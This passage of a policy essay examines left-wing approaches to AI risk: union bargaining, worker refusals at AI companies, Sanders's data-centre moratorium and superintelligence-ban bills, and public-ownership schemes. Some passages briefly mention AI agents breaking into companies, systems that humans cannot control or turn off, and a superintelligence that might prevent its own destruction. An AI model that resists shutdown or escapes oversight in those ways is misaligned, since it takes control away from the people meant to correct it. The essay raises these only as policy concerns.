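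Sterri and Skjelbred's reply to the objection that unrest would come too late also looks weaker than it did in 2025. They expected automation to come before dangerous systems, because investors need to see profits before they pay for more powerful models. But by the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into several companies, while the Stanford economists had found no widespread displacement. OpenAI had also increased its revenue enormously without putting much of the workforce out of work. Dangerous abilities may therefore arrive well before the unrest that is supposed to prevent them.

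Workers have numbers and a direct reason to care, and AI safety groups lack both. This basic insight doesn't depend on making anyone suffer. A safety group could support the protections that unions want now and ask for the unions' help with frontier research in return.

### What unions have demanded

Unions have mostly used their power to control how employers use AI, not whether companies build it. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement it won, studios can't credit AI as a writer or make writers use it, and they must tell writers when material they give them came from AI. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of performers. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that would make employers consult workers before using AI for important decisions about them, and let workers ask for a human to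 review those decisions.

In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers in the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and a contract a few months later that kept a ban on fully automated equipment. They won these terms because ships couldn't unload without them, and a port that had already automated would have had much less reason to agree.

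Sanders's staff wanted to more than double union membership, let workers elect at least 45 per cent of the directors of large companies, and introduce a 32-hour week without loss of pay. The sociologist Juliet Schor told the same Senate committee in October 2025 that shorter hours, and the 32-hour week in particular, had to be a significant part of the response, and she also discussed how to share the gains from AI (Schor 2025). Shorter hours could preserve some bargaining power as well as income by spreading the remaining work among more people. But none of these measures makes an employer need workers. A union with twice as many members would still struggle against a company that could run without those workers, unless the union had seats on the board or legal backing.

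Few unions have campaigned on extinction or loss of control, but SAG-AFTRA urged Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, which most of the large AI companies lobbied against. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers, a traditional union concern. In September 2024 Newsom signed two bills SAG-AFTRA wanted on digital copies of performers, and twelve days later he vetoed SB 1047. The actors had shown a year earlier that they could shut down Hollywood over digital copies, but nobody expected them to strike over the testing of AI models.

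### Refusal inside the AI companies

The workers who build AI are best placed to slow it down. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Soon afterwards the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military work.

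Other staff have organised around catastrophic risk. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation. Until shortly before then, departing OpenAI staff had risked losing their shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. That September, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies publicly supported SB 1047, which put many of them at odds with their employers.

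In July 2026 AI company staff issued the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Dario Amodei published an essay with a very similar title, calling for companies to coordinate the pace of development. The letter may have persuaded him, but so may the Hugging Face break-in, which happened in between. A letter also leaves the decision with executives, whereas a refusal to work would delay the next model whether or not they agreed.

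In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the company brought back Sam Altman. This is the most effective threat to walk out of an AI company so far, but its purpose was the opposite of what socialists want when they hope that AI workers will restrain their employers. Those socialists have to address the shares that many AI workers own, as well as the workers' right to organise.

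These workers may also have less time than others to use their power to refuse. Drago and Laine wrote in a 2025 footnote that programmers had great bargaining power at least until AI recently got better at programming. The companies are now trying to automate AI research itself, and an engineer who helps them succeed will find it harder to stop the next project by refusing to work on it.

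## The Sanders bills and the alliances behind them

An AI company can replace an engineer who refuses to train a dangerous model, but it would find a law much harder to avoid. In 2026 Bernie Sanders, the best-known socialist in the United States, introduced two bills to slow AI down, neither of which Congress has passed. The first would stop construction of AI data centres, and the second would permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

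### From jobs to extinction

In 2025, Sanders talked about AI mostly in terms of work and power. In a November interview with NBC, reported in Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025), he said he wanted to break up companies like OpenAI so that the technology would benefit "ordinary people". He also worried that robotic soldiers would give politicians less reason to avoid war, since they would be risking only machines. A month later he told CNN that technology billionaires weren't staying up at night worrying about workers. "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" he asked, as Bowden reported in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*.

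In July 2025 Sanders told Gizmodo that some very knowledgeable people feared losing control of AI, but the argument became prominent in his speeches and bills only in 2026. That February, according to the Congressional Record (2026), he told the Senate that AI and robotics were the start of the most profound technological revolution in world history. In April he held a panel with American and Chinese scientists. In September, after AI agents had broken into several companies, he proposed the ban. By 2 December he was telling the Senate that his greatest concern was what advanced AI might do to "the very future of the human race", as Yeni Şafak reported.

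Sanders didn't have to abandon his earlier views to worry about extinction. His complaint about jobs was that a few rich men were making a decision that would harm everyone else, and extinction is the most extreme form of that harm. He had also never committed to the view that language models can't think, so he had nothing to retract when they improved.

Sanders says he relies on experts to judge the danger. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Relying on experts is reasonable for a senator, but he mostly quotes those who are worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, thinks the danger is exaggerated.

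Some of the evidence in the December speech was weak. Sanders listed recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email, and a multi-day outage in a classified communications system at the National Security Agency. He said these could be "the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). But ordinary faults also shut down banks, as one at Amazon did in October 2025, so an outage is weak evidence about AI until somebody traces it to an AI system.

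His comparison with consumer safety was better. If a restaurant made its customers sick, he said, the health department would close it. But officials usually close a restaurant after people fall ill, which would be too late to prevent extinction. Drug approval is a closer comparison, because a company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Both of his bills would require something similar for AI.

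### The data centre moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, begins with statements and plans from ten prominent people. Six entries are about jobs. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, for example, predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Only Hinton's entry gives a probability of extinction. The bill also gives the fortunes of five of the men, from Bill Gates's $101 billion to Elon Musk's $826.6 billion. A second list quotes people who have called for regulation or a pause, including Musk again.

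These findings would annoy left-wing critics who regard executives' predictions as advertising. Suleyman's forecast is also a claim about what Microsoft's products will be able to do. The bill treats such statements as admissions, which they aren't if the executives are exaggerating their products' power.

The bill would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It would cover any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It would also cover any site of more than 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. This second test doesn't require the computers to run AI, so read literally, it covers El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer of about 30 megawatts that the American government uses to simulate nuclear weapons.

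Companies could keep existing data centres open and train their next models on the machines they already had. But replacing old chips with better ones would probably count as upgrading, so the halt would restrict companies more each year.

The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and ensured three things:

- The federal government reviews AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families' wellbeing, privacy and civil rights, or "the future of humanity".
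- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- New data centres don't raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no subsidies and create union jobs, and the communities they affect can reject them.

Read strictly, the third condition might never be met, because every large data centre uses a lot of electricity and has some effect on its surroundings. But a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without satisfying any of the conditions. The conditions are an opening offer. Companies that want to build would have a reason to support laws on jobs and safety in exchange for permission, much as an employer settles a strike to restart production.

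Someone worried about extinction would find the bill badly aimed, because it treats a data centre that runs a hospital's software like one that trains a frontier model. Its advantage is that inspectors can find a building site far more easily than a training run. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to firms that broke the rules, though the bill includes no fines or prison terms.

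The bill would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The ban would apply as soon as the bill passed, when the United States would have a moratorium but none of the laws it was demanding from others. Probably no country would qualify, including close allies. The European Union regulates AI, but it doesn't give local communities a veto over data centres or require the centres to create union jobs.

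Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill with Sanders and introduced the House version on 24 June, with nine co-sponsors. The March release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, said the bill would stop a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet" and protect "the future of humanity". The June release, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, omits the first phrase and, in the same list of things to protect, replaces the second with "long-term economic and social stability". It doesn't explain the change, but someone who doubts that AI could kill everyone would find the new wording easier to support. Ocasio-Cortez did speak of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", though her examples were surveillance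 by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the second bill on 3 September with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. By then their case was stronger than it had been in March because of the companies' own incidents.

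The permanent part of the bill would make it illegal to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. It would also restrict AI with certain dangerous abilities. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar particularly wanted to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. He also mentioned a ban on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons.

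The temporary part is a pause on other advanced AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a figure the new department's secretary would adjust every year. President Biden's 2023 order, which critics on the left thought too lenient, set its main threshold ten times higher. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the Sanders bill's threshold is low enough to include a model from 2023.

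During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that hadn't already been released. People could keep using existing chatbots. But unless the bill makes an exception, a company that found its model giving out instructions for making a virus couldn't retrain it to stop.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. This gives the industry an unusual reason to want the department staffed quickly. A president who opposed the law and refused to appoint anyone would only prolong the pause. After the pause, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled.

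People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for 10 years. Tom's Guide says the prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals outside the companies. Companies could lose their intellectual property or face what Sanders calls the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk (2026) explains would force a firm to dissolve and cancel its charter. Limited liability wouldn't keep executives out of prison, so the bill gives them a personal reason to be careful.

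The published summaries of this bill don't mention jobs, electricity bills or unions, all of which were in the March bill. Someone who believes that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms could cite this difference as an example. Sanders could answer that he hasn't dropped the March bill, and that he has also proposed a public ownership scheme, as The New Republic notes in *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”*. How he spends his time in the next Congress will be better evidence of his priorities than either bill.

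### What counts as superintelligence

The sponsors have described the banned systems in more than one way. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's first summary, applies the ban to any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that a developer could easily modify to have them. The release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, applies it to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

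| System | First summary | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| A chess program that beats everyone | Legal | Legal |
| A system as good as people at most intellectual work, but no better | Banned | Legal with approval |
| A system slightly below that level, which a developer could easily improve | Banned | Legal with approval |
| A system better than people at most intellectual work | Banned | Banned |
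| A system weaker than people at most things, but able to overthrow the US government | Banned | Banned |

The first wording would have banned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the leading companies say they are trying to build, as well as superintelligence. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the first wording would have banned Astra. Under the later wording, OpenAI could keep selling it, and the ban would apply to some future model.

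It isn't clear that the sponsors retreated deliberately. The 3 September press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, already referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence", so the documents differed from the first day.

The later wording is easier to defend, but it would let developers get very close to the forbidden level. A company could legally build a system that equalled its best researchers, run a million copies of it, and have them look for the next improvement. The separate restriction on recursive self-improvement matters so much because, without it, the ban might not apply until the dangerous step had become easy.

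Neither wording specifies which humans the system has to outperform. A model may write better legal letters than most adults but worse ones than a good lawyer. There is also no agreed list of domains, so a company could argue that its model exceeded people in only 49 out of 100 domains. The test of whether a system could disempower humanity avoids this problem but is harder to apply, because nobody can safely run the experiment.

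The first summary also covered systems able to overthrow humanity by "undermining the U.S. government". The left should be glad that the later release omits this phrase, since a hostile administration could claim that almost any tool its opponents used to organise was undermining the government.

In an interview clip, Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar defined superintelligence more simply, as AI so powerful that people cannot "control it or turn it off". That definition would allow a superintelligence that obeyed its owner, but both written versions would ban it. The written versions therefore protect against an oligarchy with obedient machines as well as against machines that escape. Casar himself warned of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

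### The mainstream alternatives

Mainstream AI safety first tried to solve the problem with voluntary frameworks, in which a company lists dangerous abilities in advance and promises to have matching safeguards before it goes further. Sanders's office quoted three such promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The office said none of them had taken "meaningful steps" to back up these promises. This was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some of its training in August, but fair about the frameworks. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and the article's title says it did so "to avoid slowing development".

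Several proposals would replace these promises with outside checks. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, which the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems. According to Congress Docket, the act is partly meant to give Congress data for later oversight. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a draft law that covers large developers' safety frameworks and independent organisations that would verify them. The draft law defines the term "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Sanders and Casar's ban is based on the opposite view, that no mitigation would make a superintelligence acceptable.

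Dario Amodei's position is between these. In September he asked for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. By the end of November he wanted what *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) calls a legal speed limit on AI that builds itself. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. These are large concessions from companies that had resisted most specific laws, but a limit on how smart superintelligence becomes assumes that somebody will build it.

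After the pause, Sanders's system would work much like Amodei's for models below the banned level. In both, a government agency or someone it trusted would test models and could block them. The important difference is that Amodei would let developers continue past the level Sanders would ban, if safety kept up.

People in AI safety had called for bans long before Sanders did. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs in 2023. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by campaigners Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and colleagues, aimed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely, and "strong public buy-in". The March bill quotes this statement among its findings. The Sanders and Casar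 ban goes further because it is permanent, although Congress could repeal it.

### Enforcement and lost benefits

A threshold based on computing power has to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a company could match a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations using an eighth as many, and the pause wouldn't cover the new model unless the secretary had lowered the threshold.

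The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary today. Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying six by its active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for each piece of text) and by the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in its training. On 1 December Jeff Bezos unveiled Amazon's Ergo, a model that people can download and modify, with 55 billion active parameters. It would reach the threshold at

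10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (6 × 55 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>13</sup>,

or 30 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025, so a developer could land on either side of the line without doing anything unusual. And once thousands of people have copies of a model like Ergo, no department can stop all of them from modifying it.

The bill could still be enforced, because the most powerful systems still need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and executives who could go to prison would probably cooperate. The department's most implausible task is to "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". A system that could disempower humanity might prevent its own destruction, so the department would have to catch companies before they built one.

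The other common objection is that a ban would give up AI's benefits. Sanders accepts that AI can help with health care and scientific research. Suppose that a superintelligence would prevent 5 million deaths a year, less than a tenth of all deaths. A one-year pause would then mean 5 million deaths that could have been prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. A 50-year ban would mean 250 million such deaths and would need to lower the chance by more than three points.

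Hinton's estimate would easily justify both the pause and the ban, provided they worked. But a sceptic who put the risk at 1 per cent could support the pause and reject the ban. The example also exaggerates the loss, because the ban would not cover specialised medical AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, exceeds human ability in one domain and was trained with far fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

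Sanders's own argument was simpler: "I would rather be safe than sorry." That is persuasive for a short pause, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary, but less so for a permanent ban, which people could also regret.

### The Future of Life Institute, company staff and Steve Bannon

Sanders's bills borrow heavily from the Future of Life Institute, and the March bill quotes its 2023 pause letter and its 2025 statement. The institute is an awkward source for a socialist because Musk was an early donor, and in 2021 the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens then worth about $665 million. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors had criticized the pause letter for ignoring exploited workers. Sanders himself attacked transhumanism in his November speech, and Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of AI safety to that movement. He seems to care less about where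 an argument came from than whether he can use it. He also added conditions about jobs and unions to the institute's demand for a pause, which addressed part of the critics' objection to the letter.

Several employees of AI companies also endorsed Sanders's September bill, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. These endorsements are hard to dismiss as advertising, because the bill would pause their employers' main business. But a few endorsements don't show what most of their colleagues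 think, and employees who own shares have a good deal to lose.

Sanders's most unlikely ally is Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist and a leading voice of the nationalist right. In September Sanders attended a conference on AI alongside Bannon and other Republicans. Bannon had already signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement and had campaigned that year against the failed proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Left and right could work together against that proposal without agreeing on anything else, because both wanted states to keep their existing power to regulate AI.

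Sanders and Bannon would find it harder to agree on a ban on superintelligence, because enforcing one requires a large federal department. Bannon said in 2017 that he wanted the "deconstruction of the administrative state", and he would presumably not want Sanders's appointees to run a new part of it. They also disagree about whom AI policy should protect. Sanders speaks of workers everywhere, while Bannon puts American citizens first and treats immigrants as rivals for their jobs.

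Naomi Klein, who appeared on a panel about AI with Sanders in 2026, listened to a great deal of Bannon's podcast and argued in *Doppelganger* (2023) that he wins followers by taking up fears the left neglects, including fear of technology companies, and combining them with hostility to outsiders. If she is right, sharing a platform with him could help him recruit. But her argument also implies that silence would be worse, because people who are frightened of AI and hear nothing from the left will listen to Bannon. Sanders can compete for them without defending Bannon's other views, and so far he seems to have done that.

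Other left-wing critics distrust the whole coalition, not only its right wing. The AI Now Institute argues that people who warn about existential risk have helped to accelerate the industry. If that is right, Sanders's new allies have helped cause the problem. But a ban would shut down the work on which the industry's valuations depend, so it would be odd for people who are helping the industry to support one.

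### A treaty with China or a quarantine

The most common objection to both bills is that China would keep developing AI. Sanders responds by citing the Cold War. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan "was smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev" and negotiate a nuclear treaty. He thinks the United States and China can do the same for AI, and the bill would make it American policy to pursue international agreements.

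The treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987 eliminated a class of missiles. Inspectors from each country visited the other's bases, and the two governments destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. This supports Sanders's claim that hostile governments can agree to give something up. But inspectors could count missiles, whereas a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a superintelligence or serving a chatbot. The treaty also lasted only until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating, and a permanent ban would need to survive many such disputes.

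Reagan also had missiles to trade, whereas the Sanders bill would have the United States stop first and then ask China to join. The March bill's findings show that many people would prefer the opposite order. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Sanders quotes both men in support of a moratorium that does not depend on others pausing.

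Bannon would rather put China under quarantine than sign a treaty with it. A quarantine would keep American chips, money and knowledge out of China, and unlike a treaty it doesn't need Beijing's consent. But it can only slow China down. American chip controls didn't stop DeepSeek from nearly catching up with OpenAI. Shutting China out also gives it more reason to build its own chips and less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, which could make a later treaty harder to reach.

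The two men's policies are more alike than their language. Sanders's March bill would also cut off China's supply of American AI hardware, and his September bill includes export controls. But under the March bill, any country could regain access to the hardware by passing comparable laws, which makes the restriction a bargaining tool rather than a permanent quarantine. A Chinese official might still see little difference, since China would have to rewrite its labour and environmental laws to satisfy the US Senate.

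Trump has rejected the premise both men start from. He told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," and ordered federal documents to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Common Dreams remarked that he seemed not to know the word had a specific meaning. But he also discussed AI with Xi Jinping that week, and Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to start a dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel is far short of a ban, but arms control has often begun with one. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they agreed to limit their missiles.

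### Voters and votes

Republicans worry about AI too. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats, including independents who lean towards each party, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Gallup found the same year that 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans and independents wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that policy, so its choice of question deserves more suspicion than Pew's.

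The parties differ more about who should be in charge. Pew found that 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. A Republican was in the White House at the time, which probably explains much of the gap. The gap is still a problem for Sanders, because the secretary of his proposed department would serve under whichever president was in office.

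In his December speech, Sanders said that 70 per cent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their communities and that 81 per cent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. He added that voters in 46 of 47 communities had just chosen to block or limit data centres. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 33 of roughly 45 restrictive measures passed. The two counts may include different kinds of measure, but opponents of data centres won most of the votes in both.

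More importantly, Landes points out that those voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A town that rejects a data centre hasn't endorsed a ban on superintelligence. The Associated Press and NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago, found that 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment in 2026, up from 41 per cent a year earlier, and that Democrats accounted for much of the increase. Sanders could draw directly on these concerns for his March bill, but to win support for his September bill he has to persuade people of a danger they haven't seen.

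Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has asked her party to make the pause and the ban a priority from the first day. Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence bill in January. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, so the bill would almost certainly need Republican votes.

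## Public ownership, planning and refusal

A ban on superintelligence would leave private companies in control of every AI system that remained legal. Many socialists also want to change who owns AI, and others want society to build much less of it. Sharing the profits from a dangerous AI system doesn't make it safer, so a new owner would reduce existential risk only if it were more able or more willing to stop developing it.

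### Three forms of public ownership

| Form | What the public owns | Who decides whether to train the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Public shareholding | Part of a company's stock, which pays dividends | The company, with some public directors on its board |
| Nationalised developer | The whole company | A public agency |
| Publicly run computing | Data centres and chips | The developer that rents them, if the public body agrees |

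Public ownership, planning and refusal all had supporters in 2026, but public shareholding got most of the attention. On 18 June, between proposing a moratorium and proposing a ban, Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) in the Senate. It would require any company with more than $200 million a year in AI sales to issue new shares to the government until the government held half its stock. This would in effect be a tax paid in shares instead of money. The LPE Project, a group of left-leaning legal scholars, notes that the Supreme Court allowed a similar tax in kind in 1929, when it let Maryland collect one in oyster shells.

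Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists Sanders's three reasons for an AI wealth fund: companies trained their models on everyone's writing and art without paying for it, voting shares would let the public steer the companies, and the public would receive the dividends.

The idea owes much to Matt Bruenig of the People's Policy Project. As Phenomenal World's *Very First Stone* describes, he proposed a Social Wealth Fund for America in 2018, a collective fund in which everyone would own an equal share. In *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026), he argued that we already know how to deal with job losses from AI. Bruenig's fund was meant to spread ownership of wealth in general, whereas Sanders's would own only AI companies and would depend on their success.

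### What the Sanders fund would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for every American. It equals about 3 per cent of American workers' earnings, which Prospect puts at almost $12 trillion in 2024, so it would be a poor substitute for wages if AI took most jobs.

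It isn't clear where the $350 billion would come from. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, support the fund, but they expect its shares to bring in only tens of billions of dollars a year. To pay the public $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. That is nearly as much as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend on data centres and other capital in 2026. The commission that managed the fund could sell shares instead. But if it sold 5 per cent of them every year, its stake in each company would fall from half to about 30 per cent in ten years, and it would lose voting power.

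### What the fund could stop

Sanders said the public "must have the ability to slow it down". The U.S. Senate text of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would give the public some of that ability. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose directors for each company's board. Those directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The fund would receive the same mix of share types as the existing owners, so a founder who controlled 60 per cent of the votes would be left with 30 per cent.

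Public directors with half the votes on a company's board could block a proposal but not pass one on their own. They could therefore refuse a large training run if the company's rules required the board to approve each one. If the chief executive could start a run without board approval, a motion to stop it might tie and fail.

A more serious problem for safety is a clause that forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. The commission would own half of every company in the domestic race, so it would be better placed than anyone to slow them all down together, but the clause might prevent this. The Washington Examiner's *Don’t fall for Bernie Sanders’s authoritarian AI power grab* warns that companies with a common owner would "act in concert rather than compete". For someone worried about race dynamics, that coordination is the best reason to have a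 common owner. An exception for safety decisions would solve the problem without allowing the companies to fix prices.

The bill also doesn't guarantee that any commissioner will know much about the danger. A summary with the same title, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, says a member will have expertise in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. An executive who left an AI company two years earlier would have that experience.

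### Whether dividends would buy off the public

Hamilton Nolan, writing from the labour left, opposes such a fund in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous*. He worries about inequality, lost jobs, people relying on AI to think for them, and superintelligence. He argues that the fund would reduce inequality but give every American a financial reason to welcome the other three, because AI companies will be worth more as they automate more jobs and build more capable systems. He would rather regulate the companies strictly and tax them heavily.

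A thousand dollars a year won't reconcile many people to losing their jobs, but voters become attached to such payments. Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, halved the state's oil dividend in 2016. Two years later Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay it in full and repay what Walker had withheld. A president who paused AI could face similar anger if the pause reduced everyone's payment.

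Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that Norway's stakes in oil companies haven't made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them has held back its climate policy. Wilkins and Tucker reply in effect that Norway's fund owns shares in more than 7,000 companies and presses them to reach net-zero emissions by 2050.

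Norway's wealth fund invests only abroad and owns on average about 1.5 per cent of each listed company, so it can oppose a chief executive without much risk to the national budget. But the Norwegian state also owns 67 per cent of the oil company Equinor, and it still licenses new drilling. A public stake of half of OpenAI would be much more like the Equinor holding, because restricting the company could reduce the state's own revenue.

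A government could avoid this conflict by taking the money and the control separately. The economist Dean Baker, who thinks AI is probably a bubble, would collect corporate tax from all companies as non-voting shares, so the government would have no special financial stake in AI. For control, it could take a golden share, which carries vetoes but no dividend. Wilkins and Tucker's best example of public power over a company is the reopening of a US Steel plant in Granite City, Illinois, and the Trump administration got its power over US Steel from a golden share. A veto over large training runs would do more for safety than a half share of the profits.

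### Nationalised laboratories and public computers

Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for full public ownership of AI companies, rather than the half in Sanders's plan. It says executives who predict that their products will wipe out jobs can hardly call nationalisation unfair. Full ownership would also remove the private shareholders, who would still want profits under Sanders's plan.

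*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes what a nationalised developer might look like. The companies' researchers would work in something like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress, and their computing would become a utility like water or electricity. The government would limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public. Schneier and Sanders call the pursuit of artificial general intelligence "fanciful and anti-social", so their plan might reduce a risk they hardly believe in. But they propose nationalisation only if investors give up on the companies, so the plan would not slow a company that investors still wanted to fund.

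A nationalised laboratory would also lose the ability to refuse the government. Anthropic used that ability in February 2026, when it turned down the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a Trotskyist publication, attacks even Sanders's half-measure as a "fusion of the capitalist state with the AI monopolies", and notes that Trump had spent more than a year negotiating his own stake in OpenAI.

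Public owners can be bad regulators too. The US Atomic Energy Commission spent two decades both promoting nuclear power and policing its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety for the sake of promotion, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A nationalised AI laboratory would need an inspector from outside the department that ran it.

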